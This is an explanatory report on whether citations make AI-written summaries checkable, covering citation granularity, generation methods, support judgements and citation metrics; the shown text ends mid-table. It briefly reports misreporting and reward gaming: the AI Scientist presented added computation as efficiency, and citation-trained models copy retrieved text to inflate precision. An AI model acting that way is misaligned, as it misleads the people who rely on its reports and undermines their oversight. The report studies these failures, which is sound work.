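# Source-Linked Summaries and Spot-Checking: Do Citations Make AI Summaries Checkable?

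## What a source-linked summary is and why one would spot-check it

A source-linked summary links its statements to the material they rest on, such as a page of a report, a paragraph of a research paper or a line of changed code. AI systems now write such summaries for search results, long documents and software projects. These systems write faster than people can read, and checking a whole summary mostly means reading the original, so a summary saves time only if the reader does not have to check all of it. The links let the reader spot-check the summary by comparing a few of the linked passages with it and deciding from the result whether to rely on the rest.

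Some of the best measurements of the difficulty come from software. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the company labeled about 90% of its code changes as AI-authored, up from almost none. Each reviewer handled roughly twice as many changes as before, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment. Revert rates and later fixes stayed flat, but a flat revert rate is weak evidence about defects that nobody looked for.

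Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its own Claude models, puts Claude's share of newly merged code above 80% in May 2026 and predicts that human review "will become the bottleneck" if people cannot keep pace. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before any of it becomes too difficult for experts to understand. If they are right, reading time is the main constraint, and a tool that saves it is useful even for material an expert could follow.

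Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, breaks the checking of a scientific paper into steps that include finding the central claims, locating the evidence for each, recovering unstated assumptions, judging whether the evidence supports the claim, and examining the methods and limitations. Every reader who wants to verify the paper has to repeat all of this work. A source link locates the evidence once for everyone, but each reader still has to judge whether it supports the claim.

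### Claims, links and support

In an invented but ordinary case, a plant manager asks an AI system to summarise a 30-page inspection report. One sentence of the summary is "the pump failed twice in March", with a link to a line in the report that reads "two pump alarms in March, one confirmed failure". The link works, and the line concerns the right pump and month and even contains the word "two". But the summary is wrong because it presents both alarms as failures, when only one failure was confirmed.

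The sentence about the pump is a *claim*, one statement that can be true or false by itself. "The pump failed twice in March and the operator replaced the seal" contains two claims, and a checker should split them because one may be right and the other wrong. A *link*, or citation, points from a claim to a source. A *span* is an exact stretch of the source, given by characters, sentences or lines. Here it is a single line of eight words.

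A passage *supports* a claim when a reader who accepts the passage, read in its context, must accept the claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) offers a simple version of this test, in which the reader puts "according to this passage" in front of the claim and asks whether the result is true. "According to the line in the report, the pump failed twice" is false, so the line does not support that claim. A fully supported claim can still be false, for example if the inspector miscounted.

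A *spot check* compares a few of a summary's claims with their linked passages to decide whether to rely on the whole summary. A manager who looks up the pump claim only because they are worried about the pump isn't spot-checking, since they are learning about that one claim and not judging the rest. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) describes a reviewer who does have to judge the rest, deciding whether an AI-written text is fit to publish "after checking only a small fraction of its claims".

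*Checkability*, finally, means that a reader can find a summary's errors with much less effort than reading the source would take. *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert's meta-analysis of 190 studies, puts the average silent reading rate for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, with most adults between 175 and 300. At 400 words a page, the inspection report is 12,000 words long and takes about 50 minutes to read, or between 40 and nearly 70 depending on the reader. If the summary makes twenty claims and comparing each with its passage takes two and a half minutes, checking them all takes as long as reading the report, so the links save time only if the reader checks just some of the claims.

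In theory, comparing a summary's claim with its linked passage may be much faster than reading the whole source. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an AI system's explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They use the example of a maze. Finding a way through takes an exhaustive search, but once somebody has drawn the path, anyone can check it by tracing it. Most explanations that researchers have tested show which factors influenced the system, which doesn't help the person tell whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld name an extracted span of text as a rare exception, at least for simple factual questions and trusted sources.

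The analogy is good only up to a point, because a path through a maze is a complete proof, whereas a line in a report may depend on a definition twenty pages earlier. Fok and Weld also note that a bad path does not show that the maze has no exit. Similarly, a cited passage that fails to support a claim does not show that the claim is false, because the support may be on another page.

### From whole document to exact span

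Links come in grades of precision, and the less precise the link, the more searching the reader has to do. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on AI systems that generate text with evidence attached. The table shows the share of those papers in each grade and what that grade would mean for the pump claim. The times cover only reading at Brysbaert's average rate, not thinking about what the words mean.

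| The link points to | What the manager would have to read | Reading time | Share of surveyed papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document | All 30 pages | About 50 minutes | 43% |
| A paragraph | Some 100 words around the line | About 25 seconds | 40% |
| A sentence | The line of eight words | About 2 seconds | 12% |
| Tokens (words or parts of words) | "one confirmed failure" | Under a second | 2% |

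The survey's search dates from February 2025, when the finer grades were growing faster than the coarse ones. The finer grades have since become ordinary product features. Anthropic (2025) introduced references to exact sentences and passages with a promise of "more verifiable, trustworthy outputs". According to the current documentation, Anthropic's *Citations*, the feature stores a link to plain text as a range of characters, together with the words found there. In the documentation's toy example, the claim that the grass is green points to characters 0 to 20 of the source. A link to a PDF is stored as a range of pages, again with the cited words. A manager who uploaded the inspection report as a PDF would therefore get a page number and a quotation to look for on that page.

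*LAQuer* (2025), a paper on letting users choose which part of a summary to trace, distinguishes how much of the summary a link covers from how much of the source it opens. A single link for a whole paragraph of summary makes the reader go through source text unrelated to the claim being checked. A link for a few words may open only part of the evidence, so the reader has to search the surrounding text for the rest.

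So finer citations are not always better, and some experimental evidence supports this. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four language models answer questions about long documents and cite their evidence. They cut the documents into pieces of 1, 2, 4 or more sentences, up to 32, and compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. An automated judge scored whether the cited pieces were relevant and together sufficient. In all 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text, the score peaked at pieces larger than the smallest available, usually four to eight sentences. When a Llama model with 70 billion parameters cited four to seven sentences at a time, the score rose from 0.51 with single-sentence pieces to 0.69 with four-sentence pieces.

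Their explanation is that sentences depend on their neighbours. For example, a model cites the sentence that names a person but misses the next one, which contains the fact. The experiment measured how well models choose citations, not how well people check them, and a link that opens a paragraph and highlights one line might help with both. In the inspection report, a reader could easily need the heading above the line about the alarms to tell which pump it concerns.

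### Designing research agents for checking

Checkability has recently become a design goal in its own right. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose that deep research agents (AI systems that search the literature, use tools and write up a report) should be designed for *claim-level auditability*. Such an agent produces a report in minutes, and they argue that a careful reader then spends more effort tracing the report than reading it, to find which passage supports each sentence, what the agent ignored and where the evidence conflicts.

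One of their examples is The AI Scientist, an automated research system from the company Sakana. It wrote a paper claiming more efficient training of neural networks, although its own experiments used 23% more computation and 18% more time. Accuracy had gone up, and the paper presented that as efficiency. The outside evaluators who found the discrepancy spent hours in the code and logs, about as much effort as doing the research themselves. Such a system is not auditable under the definition that Rasheed and colleagues propose, which requires that independent reviewers can verify an agent's claims with far less effort than generating them took. The reviewers must be able to do this using only the output, the cited sources and a structured record that ties each claim to its evidence through the agent's reasoning steps.

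They turn the definition into four measures:

- *Provenance coverage* is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source.
- *Provenance soundness* is the share of claim-and-source pairs in which the source entails the claim, judged by a score that must exceed a set threshold.
- *Contradiction transparency* is the number of conflicts between sources that the agent reports, divided by the number that exist.
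- *Audit effort* is the average time in minutes that a domain expert needs to verify a claim.

In an illustrative example with four sources and three claims, an agent that keeps no record of its reasoning scores 0.33 on coverage, 0.25 on soundness and 0 on contradiction transparency, while one that records its steps scores 1 on all three. The example shows how the scores are calculated and doesn't test how working agents would perform.

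The effort of checking a report should be compared only with the human labour that the report replaces, which for a summary is reading the source. If an agent writes its report in five minutes, hardly any human check can take far less time than that. Audit effort is also measured by timing experts who have agreed to check. A reader with other work to do may never open a link, and none of the four measures would capture that.

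### Six premises

A reader who spot-checks a summary follows a few of its links and, if the claims hold, relies on the whole summary. This is reasonable only if six things are true.

1. *The link opens the passage it names.* Otherwise there is nothing to compare. Web pages vanish or change, and a range of characters fits only one version of a text: a new paragraph on page one of the inspection report would shift every position after it. The pump link passes.

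2. *The passage supports the claim.* Here the pump link fails. This premise has an odd place in the argument, because it is the very thing that a spot check tests, so it need not hold for every claim. But if it failed for half of them, reviewers would reject nearly every summary they looked at and might as well read the sources. If it never failed, checking would be a waste of time. Spot-checking is useful somewhere in between, which makes it important to know the actual share of links that pass, the *citation precision* that researchers measured for four search engines in the audit described in Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023).

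3. *Comparing the two is cheaper than reading the source, and gives correct verdicts.* The two halves can come apart. A manager who glances at the line, sees "two", "pump" and "March" and moves on has made a cheap comparison and reached the wrong verdict. One who goes through the maintenance log to learn what the inspector means by "confirmed" will probably get it right, at a price that defeats the purpose.

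4. *Reviewers do compare, and do not take the link itself as proof.* A link that nobody opens still looks like evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats the reviewer who skims a code change as making a cost-benefit decision: when the harm from a missed defect feels remote, shallow review is the rational response even for someone who intends to be careful. The remedy on offer there is that verification "must be cheaper than uncritical acceptance". Taken literally that is impossible, since uncritical acceptance costs nothing at the time. A low price for checking therefore cannot secure this premise alone; the reviewer must also expect that errors occur and that they matter.

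5. *Checked claims are informative about unchecked ones.* Say the manager checks five of the twenty claims and all five hold. That licenses a belief about the other fifteen only if the five resemble them in the relevant way. They may not. People tend to pick what is easy to compare, such as a date or a name, and a system might copy dates faithfully while garbling statements about causes. Without this premise a spot check yields five verified claims and no verdict on the summary.

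6. *A reader can notice what the summary leaves out.* Links start from claims, so a passage that gave rise to no claim has no link. If page 22 of the inspection report records that the backup pump was out of service, and the summary has no sentence about it, all twenty claims could pass a perfect check and the manager would still be badly informed. Noticing the gap would take something other than the links, perhaps the report's table of contents, or simply knowing that a plant with one unreliable pump ought to have a second.

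## How systems attach claims to passages

The first of the six premises is that a link opens the passage it names. Whether this holds depends mostly on which part of the system makes the link. If a language model writes its own citations, it can write one that leads nowhere. Having a program look up each link in a stored table of passages prevents this. With either method, the passage may still not support the claim.

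Some systems link claims to passages as they write, some choose the passages first and write from them, and some finish the text and then search for passages to cite. A fourth group uses ordinary software to produce the link, or even the quoted value. Products often combine these methods, as Anthropic's Citations feature does.

### Citing while writing

The simplest method uses only a prompt. The system splits the sources into numbered passages and gives them to the model with the question and an instruction to end each sentence with the numbers of the passages it is based on. The model then writes the sentences and citation numbers in one pass, predicting each number the same way it predicts a word.

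OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), an early system of this kind, searched the web and answered questions with references. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) gave a verbatim quotation with each answer. As Guan (2026) notes in *Attributable by Construction*, a program can check a quotation by searching the source for the same words, and if they aren't there, the model made them up. But GopherCite's quotations supported the answer as a whole, not its individual sentences. The benchmark ALCE (2023) asked for citations for each sentence, though each citation pointed to a whole passage.

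ALCE also automated scoring. An entailment model, a program trained to judge whether one text follows from another, estimates citation precision and *citation recall*, the share of statements that their cited sources fully support. Researchers usually combine the two in a *citation F1* score, their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. *FineRef* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores of early chat models on ALCE. ChatGPT scored 73 out of 100 on factual questions and 51 on open-ended ones, and GPT-4 did slightly worse on both.

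Suppose the system has split the inspection report into numbered sentences, and sentence 412 is the one about the two pump alarms. The model writes "the pump failed twice in March" and then has to cite a sentence by number. If it writes 412, the link opens the right sentence, but the claim misreads it. If it writes 421, the link opens a different sentence, perhaps about a valve. If it writes 4120, the link opens nothing. A program can catch 4120 by checking it against the number of sentences in the report. That check can't detect that 421 is the wrong sentence, because 421 is also a valid number, or that the claim misreads sentence 412.

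A model can also get the answer right and the citation wrong. When Wang and colleagues varied the size of the cited pieces, the best size raised citation F1 by 18 to 59% over single sentences, depending on the model, but changed answer correctness by only −2.3% to +4.4%. Larger models did not always cite better. For statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences in pieces of two, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.54 and one with 70 billion scored 0.40, but the larger model scored higher with pieces of four.

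Small models cite badly when they are prompted to cite but not trained to. In *SelfCite* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged a citation F1 of 20 on a long-document test, compared with 66 for GPT-4o. Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 therefore went into training models to cite.

Peng and colleagues train a model to correct its own citations. The model drafts an answer, labels each citation as correct, mismatched (the passage does not support the sentence) or irrelevant (the passage supports the sentence but is unrelated to the question), and then writes a corrected version. For the first training examples, small specialised models supplied the labels and a stronger language model wrote the corrections. A correction was kept only if both the citations and the answer improved on the draft. A second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and training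 makes the high-scoring ones more likely. On ALCE's factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model reached a citation F1 of 85, up from 56 with prompting alone. Similar automatic judges labelled the training data and scored the result, so part of the gain may come from learning what such judges accept.

The same worry applies to any citation reward. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, computes its citation reward as 0.6 times an F1 score for support plus 0.4 times a score for the structure of the citations. If both scores run from 0 to 1, an answer whose citations are perfectly formed but support nothing still scores 0.4. The automatic judge may also rate a statement as fully supported when "most information" in it comes from the cited snippet, so the pump claim might well pass.

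A model can also earn the reward by copying. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes answers that repeat retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision. The source always supports a copied sentence, but copied sentences make a poor summary. To counter this, the paper has a second model revise the scoring criteria throughout training, so that it can add a penalty when such behaviour appears.

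In *MCite-RL* (2026), which deals with sources that include images, a model trained without a citation reward improved slightly in citation precision, then levelled off early. Adding an explicit reward raised precision further. *C²-Cite* (2026) uses training meant to tie each citation number more closely to the content it stands for.

When a model writes its own citations, it also determines which sentences get none. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, asked 402 people and 11 models which sentence in a pair from Wikipedia should have a citation. All the models picked sentences with numbers less often than people did, from 0.6% less often for GPT-5 to 22.6% for Mistral Small. Sentences with personal names showed a similar pattern. Further training on the human choices improved agreement by 9 to 12% in three of five models and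 slightly lowered it in the other two. The study didn't measure how many citations are missing in practice, because the models chose between sentences rather than writing summaries. But the results suggest that a claim like "failed twice", which a reader would want to check, is somewhat more likely to have no link.

Training makes all these failures rarer but can't eliminate any of them, so the number in any given sentence may still be missing, wrong or out of range.

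### Selecting the evidence first

In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) have the model select source text before it writes the summary. The model copies out the spans that the summary should draw on. A program then searches the source for each span by matching characters and discards any it can't find. The model groups the remaining spans, with one group for each sentence of the summary, and writes the sentences one at a time, each from its own group. Each group becomes its sentence's citation, so there is no need to trace the sentence back to its source afterwards.

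Human annotators checked sentences from one version of the method and from an ALCE-style prompt that cites whole documents. On question answering, they found 94% of the method's sentences fully supported, against 88% of the prompt's. On summaries of several documents, the method did worse, with 80% against 89%. The comparison on summaries is a little unfair, because the prompt cited an average of 844 tokens per sentence and the method 75, and a longer passage is more likely to contain the support. About 42% of the 109 sentences that annotators rejected had partial support, and the missing detail was often in the same or the next sentence of the source. The model is given the selected spans with their surrounding text, and evidently it uses details from that text that the citation doesn't cover.

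Guan's framework, CAMS, selects claims where Slobodkin and colleagues select spans. It handles several documents on the same subject and works in five steps:

1. *Extraction.* A language model breaks each document into claims and copies out the quotation behind each one. A program finds the quotation in the document and stores its position. The model never reports positions, because models miscount them.
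2. *Clustering.* The system merges claims from different documents that state the same fact. Similar wording is not enough, since "30 killed" and "47 killed" are nearly identical as text, so an entailment model must also find that each claim follows from the other.
3. *Selection.* A small ranking model picks clusters that are important, well backed by their own quotations and not repetitive.
4. *Rewriting.* The language model turns the selected claims into prose and must end every sentence with the identifiers of the clusters it used.
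5. *Verification.* An entailment model checks each sentence against its spans, first as a whole and then fact by fact. The system attempts at most two repairs and deletes a sentence that still fails.

Every sentence that reaches the reader therefore carries at least one identifier, and a stored table links every identifier to actual text in a source document. This holds however badly the models perform. Guan calls it the *provenance invariant* and points out that it is easy to achieve, since any system that forces identifiers and keeps the table has it. The selection and verification steps make it more likely that the linked text supports the claim, but they don't guarantee it. When annotators checked 255 claims from CAMS, all of the links worked, but only 89% of the claims were fully supported.

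Guan also measured the steps at which support gets lost. The pump examples in the table are invented.

| What goes wrong | How it might affect the pump claim | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| The claim misreads its own quotation | "Failed twice", from a line about two alarms and one failure | 10% of extracted claims, 6% after filtering |
| The system fills in the wrong context | The line says "pump" and the claim says "backup pump" | 12% of claims |
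| The quotation occurs twice and the link opens the wrong place | "Seal replaced" stands on pages 4 and 19 | 4% of quotations |
| The system merges claims that differ | "Two failures" in another report joins "two alarms" in this one | 3% |
| The entailment model misjudges | It accepts the pump claim | It found 65% of real contradictions, and 81% of those it reported were real |

The rates don't add up to the final error rate, because later steps repair some of the earlier errors. All the rates come from English news articles, and a weaker language model would probably do worse. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of quotations that the program could find fell from 97% to about 90%.

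Part of the guarantee comes from CAMS dropping every claim whose quotation it can't find and every sentence it can't repair. Where another system would show a broken or unsupported link, CAMS leaves the material out, and the reader can't see the omission. CAMS also costs about eight times as much to run as a single prompt that asks for a summary with citations.

### Adding links afterwards

A system can also write the whole text first, then search for sources that support it and edit the text if needed, as *SAFE* (2025) describes. RARR (2023) is the best-known example. The method works on any text, whether a person or a model wrote it. But the search is hard because, as Slobodkin and colleagues observe, the system has to find the right snippets among all the possible combinations in the source documents.

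Three prompts are enough to link claims to passages when the source is a single document that the model has just summarised. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) have GPT-4 summarise a medical note, split the summary into the smallest possible claims and match each claim to a passage in the note. Clinicians reviewed 159 of the resulting links and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off and 12 wrong. One of the slightly-off links matched "sore throat and cough" to "rhinopharyngitis", a condition that often but not always has those symptoms.

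Most of the wrong links came from hallucinations, statements in the summary with no basis in the note. The matching step either leaves these claims unlinked or links them to whatever related passage it finds. In one case, the summary said the doctor ordered extra tests for blood pressure, and the link led to a line that called the patient's hypertension stable. That line doesn't support the claim, but a reader who follows the link can see that the summary is wrong. The pump link would work the same way, since the line about the two alarms is also the closest match for the false claim about two failures.

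Kambhamettu and colleagues add that their links may not reflect how the model produced the summary. The matching step searches for a passage that fits, but the model may have used a different passage or none at all.

In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) examined whether it is better to cite during writing or afterwards. They tested eight methods on four datasets, nearly all with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives their results for the most elaborate method of each kind. *Coverage* is the share of the dataset's reference citations that appear in the answer, and *correctness* is an F1 score against those citations.

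| Dataset | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (questions) | 37% | 75% | 21% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 78% | 12% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% | 99% | 27% | 26% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 27% | 74% | 94% | 77% |

Two expert annotators also judged more answers to be properly backed when citations were added after writing (78%, averaged over all methods) than when they were added during writing (69%). At least one citation was invented or came from outside the collection in 37% of answers with citations added afterwards and 41% of those with citations added during writing. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards in high-stakes uses and citing during writing where precision matters most, such as when checking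 a single claim.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. The elaborate methods differ in much more than timing, since the one that cites afterwards also retrieves evidence repeatedly and verifies it. Among the simpler methods that only add retrieval to each approach, citing afterwards still had higher coverage on all four datasets, but citing during writing was more correct on three of them. Oddly, although the paper concludes that retrieval matters most, a bare prompt without retrieval reached a correctness of 88% on ALCE, more than double that of any other method. The paper counts this prompt as citing afterwards, but the prompt asks for the answer and the citations in a single response.

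Guan ran a more controlled test that kept the claims, clusters and rewriting model the same and changed only when citations were added. Citation precision was 84% when the model cited as it wrote and 79% when a search assigned citations later. The later search also found no adequate citation for 11% of the sentences, and it tended to cite only the best match when a sentence drew on several sources. Timing seems to affect whether a sentence has a citation more than whether the citation is correct, at least in a system that forces the model to cite.

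### Leaving the pointer to software

In Anthropic's Citations feature, software splits the documents into sentences before the model sees them. The model adds citations in a fixed format as it writes, and the software converts each one into a position in the document and copies the text at that position. The model doesn't type the quotation or count the characters, so it can't get either wrong. In May 2026, Anthropic's documentation described the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The November 2026 version describes the same mechanism but omits the guarantee.

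Software can completely eliminate broken pointers. In Anthropic's launch announcement, the financial software company Endex reports that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10% to 0% after it adopted the feature. This is a customer testimonial, not a study, but 0% is plausible when a program looks up the pointers.

In the pump example, the model again writes "the pump failed twice in March" and cites sentence 412. The software finds that sentence 412 runs from character 45,100 to character 45,147, copies out "two pump alarms in March, one confirmed failure" and attaches this text to the claim. This method ensures that the citation points to a real passage, but no step compares the passage with the claim, so the software would attach the same text to any claim that cited sentence 412. Here the claim is false, because the passage reports only one confirmed failure.

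The guarantee covers only the citations that the model makes, and the model may not make any. Anthropic's documentation advises developers who want to extract particular values from a document to check that each field has both a value and a citation, because the interface guarantees neither. A scanned PDF without extractable text can't be cited, which would rule out many older inspection reports. The character range applies only to the version of the report that the user supplied, although the manager can still search a later version for the quotation.

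On the open web, no such lookup ensures that a link works, but broken links are a smaller problem than links to pages that don't support the claim. The leading models tested in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) nearly always linked to a working page and usually to a relevant one, but the page supported the claim far less often.

*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SymGen, a method that also has a program, rather than the model, fill in the value itself. SymGen is for structured data, such as the statistics of a basketball game. Where a value belongs in the text, the model writes the name of a field, such as the one for the visiting team's city, and the program replaces the name with the value from the data, in this case "Portland". A reader who moves the cursor over the value sees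 which field it came from.

The model could still name the wrong field, so three of the researchers checked the references in 20 game summaries. With GPT-3.5, 99.8% pointed to the right field, and with GPT-4, 99.5% did. For comparison, the researchers had a simple program add the links afterwards by searching the finished text for each value in the data. Its links were right only 35% and 46% of the time, respectively, since a number like 12 can stand for points, rebounds or minutes. In this case, at least, the model had information while writing that a simple search couldn't recover later.

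SymGen has its own weaknesses. If the model names a field that doesn't exist, the word "undefined" appears in the text. This happened in up to 4% of outputs, depending on the model and the task, but the error is easy to spot. The model can also combine fields, for instance by adding two numbers. The reference then leads to the two original numbers, and the reader has to judge whether adding them made sense. The words between the values come from the model and have no reference.

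The pump claim goes wrong in those words. Suppose the plant has a database that records two alarms and one confirmed failure for the pump in March. The model writes that the pump failed a certain number of times and leaves a field for the number. If it names the field for confirmed failures, the program fills in 1 and the sentence is true. If it names the field for alarms, the program fills in 2, an exact copy of a real value, and the manager reads the same false claim as before. The mistake is in the word "failed", which no program checks. But the manager can notice it just by moving the cursor over the 2 and seeing that it counts alarms.

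## When a passage supports a claim

A link that opens the right passage satisfies only the first premise. The second premise is that the passage supports the claim, and deciding this takes judgement. Even trained judges often disagree, partly because they have different ideas of what counts as support.

Under the strict definition given earlier, a passage supports a claim if anyone who accepts the passage must accept the claim. Rashkin and colleagues' formal version of the "according to this passage" test also requires the claim to have a clear meaning. If a summary says "it failed twice", a judge has to work out the full statement from the earlier sentences, such as "the pump failed twice in March", and test that. The claim also needs a date, since "the pump failed last month" can be true in April and false in May. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators decide whether a claim was clear before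 they saw the source. People who can see the source tend to use it to fill in the gaps in a vague claim.

Under the formal test, a passage supports a claim if an ordinary reader would agree that it does, but the test doesn't specify how confident that reader must be. Two careful judges can therefore apply the same definition and require different levels of confidence.

### Relevance, truth and reliability

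A passage can be on the right topic without supporting the claim, and it can support a claim that is false. The table illustrates this with invented examples for the claim "the pump failed twice in March".

| What the linked passage says | What happened | On topic? | Supports the claim? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Two pump alarms in March, one confirmed failure" | One failure | Yes | No | No |
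| The same line | Two failures, one of which the inspector missed | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The pump failed twice in March" | One failure, which the inspector counted twice | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The pump failed twice in March", in an unsigned note | Two failures | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A reader who compares the claim with the passage learns only what is in the fourth column. In the second case, the summary happens to be right, but the reader would still be right to fail it on this comparison. In the last case, nothing is wrong, but the manager has little reason to believe an unsigned note.

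Reliability matters more when the links lead to many different sources. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) describe an answer about Newton's first law that cites a science-fiction film script for the concept of inertia. The script supports the sentence, but a physics book would be a better source. Rashkin and colleagues leave source quality to a separate measure, which keeps the definition of support simple but means that an answer can score high for support while citing bad sources.

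### Hard cases

Paraphrase is harmless if it keeps the source's meaning, but a word that is only close in meaning can leave a claim unsupported. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source about a man who had apparently led the Party before he "fell out of favor with the regime". The claim was that he had been an important member of the Party but became a traitor. GPT-3.5 labelled the claim as supported, with the explanation that falling out of favour "aligns with" becoming a traitor. The human annotators rejected it, since a leader can lose favour without betraying anybody.

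A passage can also support a claim it doesn't state. Rashkin and colleagues use a passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968. It supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out. In another of their examples, the passage gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the cinema versions.

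The rules differ on how to treat this sort of background knowledge. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), annotators gave a separate label to sentences that they could verify only by combining the document with outside knowledge, and they had to cite a web page for that knowledge. The automated judge in *Averaging Bias* (2026) was told to accept only what the source directly supports or "trivially" entails, and to reject a sentence when in doubt. The claim about the trilogy would get the separate label under the first rule and might well fail under the second.

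Some claims need two passages to support them. Suppose page 12 of the inspection report records a pump failure in March and page 19 records one in April. Neither page alone supports "the pump failed in both March and April", but together they do, provided that both refer to the same pump. A judge who checks each link separately would find both citations inadequate, even though the claim is supported.

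Dropping a qualifier can make a faithful sentence false, even if the remaining words are unchanged. The sentence "the seal should last until June if the load stays below 80%" does not support the claim that the seal should last until June. Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to reject a claim that leaves out important context or changes even slight details. A link that highlights only the words before "if" could mislead the reader, because the highlighted text would match the claim exactly.

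The remaining case is a source that is itself wrong. If an inspector miscounts, comparing the claim with the passage can't reveal the error. But if the inspector corrects the number in a footnote, the original line, read in context, no longer supports the claim. A reader who sees only the highlighted line can't know about the correction.

### Kinds of support

Most audits sort claims into supported and unsupported, sometimes with "partially supported" in between. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) argue in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* that these labels hide how a claim was derived from its source. They gave four commercial AI systems a fictional quarterly report with the words "Total revenue reached $847.2 million" and asked for the company's revenue. One system repeated the figure, and another quoted it with the surrounding words. A third rounded it to "over $847 million".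 The fourth wrote that "revenue" in the quarter was $847.2 million, which assumes that the person asking meant total revenue. All four answers count as supported. If the question is whether the company is doing well, no single line in the report can answer it, and the system has to decide what "doing well" means.

They propose a taxonomy of *support relations* to show such differences. This is a research plan and the list is not final, but the candidates include direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction, and deduction that depends on an extra assumption. The table applies them to the line "two pump alarms in March, one confirmed failure", using invented claims.

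| Relation | Claim in the summary | What the reader has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | The report lists "two pump alarms in March" | Whether the words match |
| Paraphrase | The pump set off two alarms in March | Whether the meaning is the same |
| Deduction | The pump failed at least once in March | Whether the conclusion follows |
| Deduction with an assumption | One of the March alarms was false | Whether an unconfirmed failure is the same as no failure |
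| Induction | The pump is becoming unreliable | Whether one or two incidents are enough to say so |

A program can check the quotation, and most people could check the paraphrase at a glance. The claim about a false alarm takes more thought, because the reader has to notice an assumption that appears in neither text. The inductive claim fails the strict definition, since a reader can accept the line and reasonably deny that the pump is becoming unreliable. Yet people often want conclusions like this from a summary. A lenient judge would probably give it the same "supported" label as the quotation. Sarkar and colleagues worry that readers who see such a label won't ask how the source supports the claim.

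Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TROVE*, have a coarser classification that they have already tried out on real texts. Their task is to trace each sentence of a text to the source sentences behind it and to name the relation:

- *Quotation* is a full or partial copy.
- *Compression* is a paraphrase or summary.
- *Inference* is a conclusion that follows logically from the source.
- *Others* covers the rest, including contradiction and negation.

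A sentence can have different relations to different sources, for example by copying a number from one and summarising two others. Unlike the relations that Sarkar and colleagues propose, these relations describe where a sentence came from and don't always imply that the source supports it.

GPT-4o first labelled 5,199 sentences in English and Chinese, and eight graduate students then spent about 510 hours correcting the labels. When different annotators labelled the same examples, their agreement on the relation (Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) was between 0.49 and 0.62, depending on the language and the number of source documents. People can evidently tell the relations apart, but not very consistently.

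A label such as "inference" could help readers see which sentences to check more carefully, but only if the system assigns it correctly. With help from a search for likely source sentences, GPT-4o recognised 62% of quotations and 62% of compressions, but only 44% of inferences. It mistook another 46% of inferences for compression, so readers relying on its labels would have thought those sentences only summarised the source when they drew a conclusion from it. Newer models may do better. The finer distinctions in Sarkar's proposal would probably be even harder to label correctly, and the paper concedes that almost any inference can be said to rest on some unstated premise.

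### Citation recall and precision

For all its faults, the simple verdict makes it possible to count. Liu, Zhang and Liang, in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, set out the two measures that most later audits use in some form:

- Citation recall = claims that their citations fully support ÷ claims that need a citation
- Citation precision = (*F* + *P*) ÷ *N*

For recall, the judge considers all of a claim's citations together. In the formula for precision, *N* is the number of citations and *F* is the number that fully support their claim alone. *P* is the number that support part of their claim, counted only when the claim's citations fully support it together and none does so alone. This rule deals with claims that need two passages. In the paper's example, a sentence says that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and it cites one source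 for each benefit. Both citations count because the sentence needs both.

Suppose the summary of the inspection report has ten claims and twelve citations, and claim 9 is the one about the pump failing twice.

| Claim | Citations | What a judge finds | Claim supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 5 (one each) | Each gives full support | Yes, all five | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | Each gives partial support, and together they give full support | Yes | 2 |
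| 7 | 2 | One gives full support, the other partial | Yes | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | One gives partial support, the other none | No | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | It gives partial support | No | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | There is nothing to check | No | 0 |
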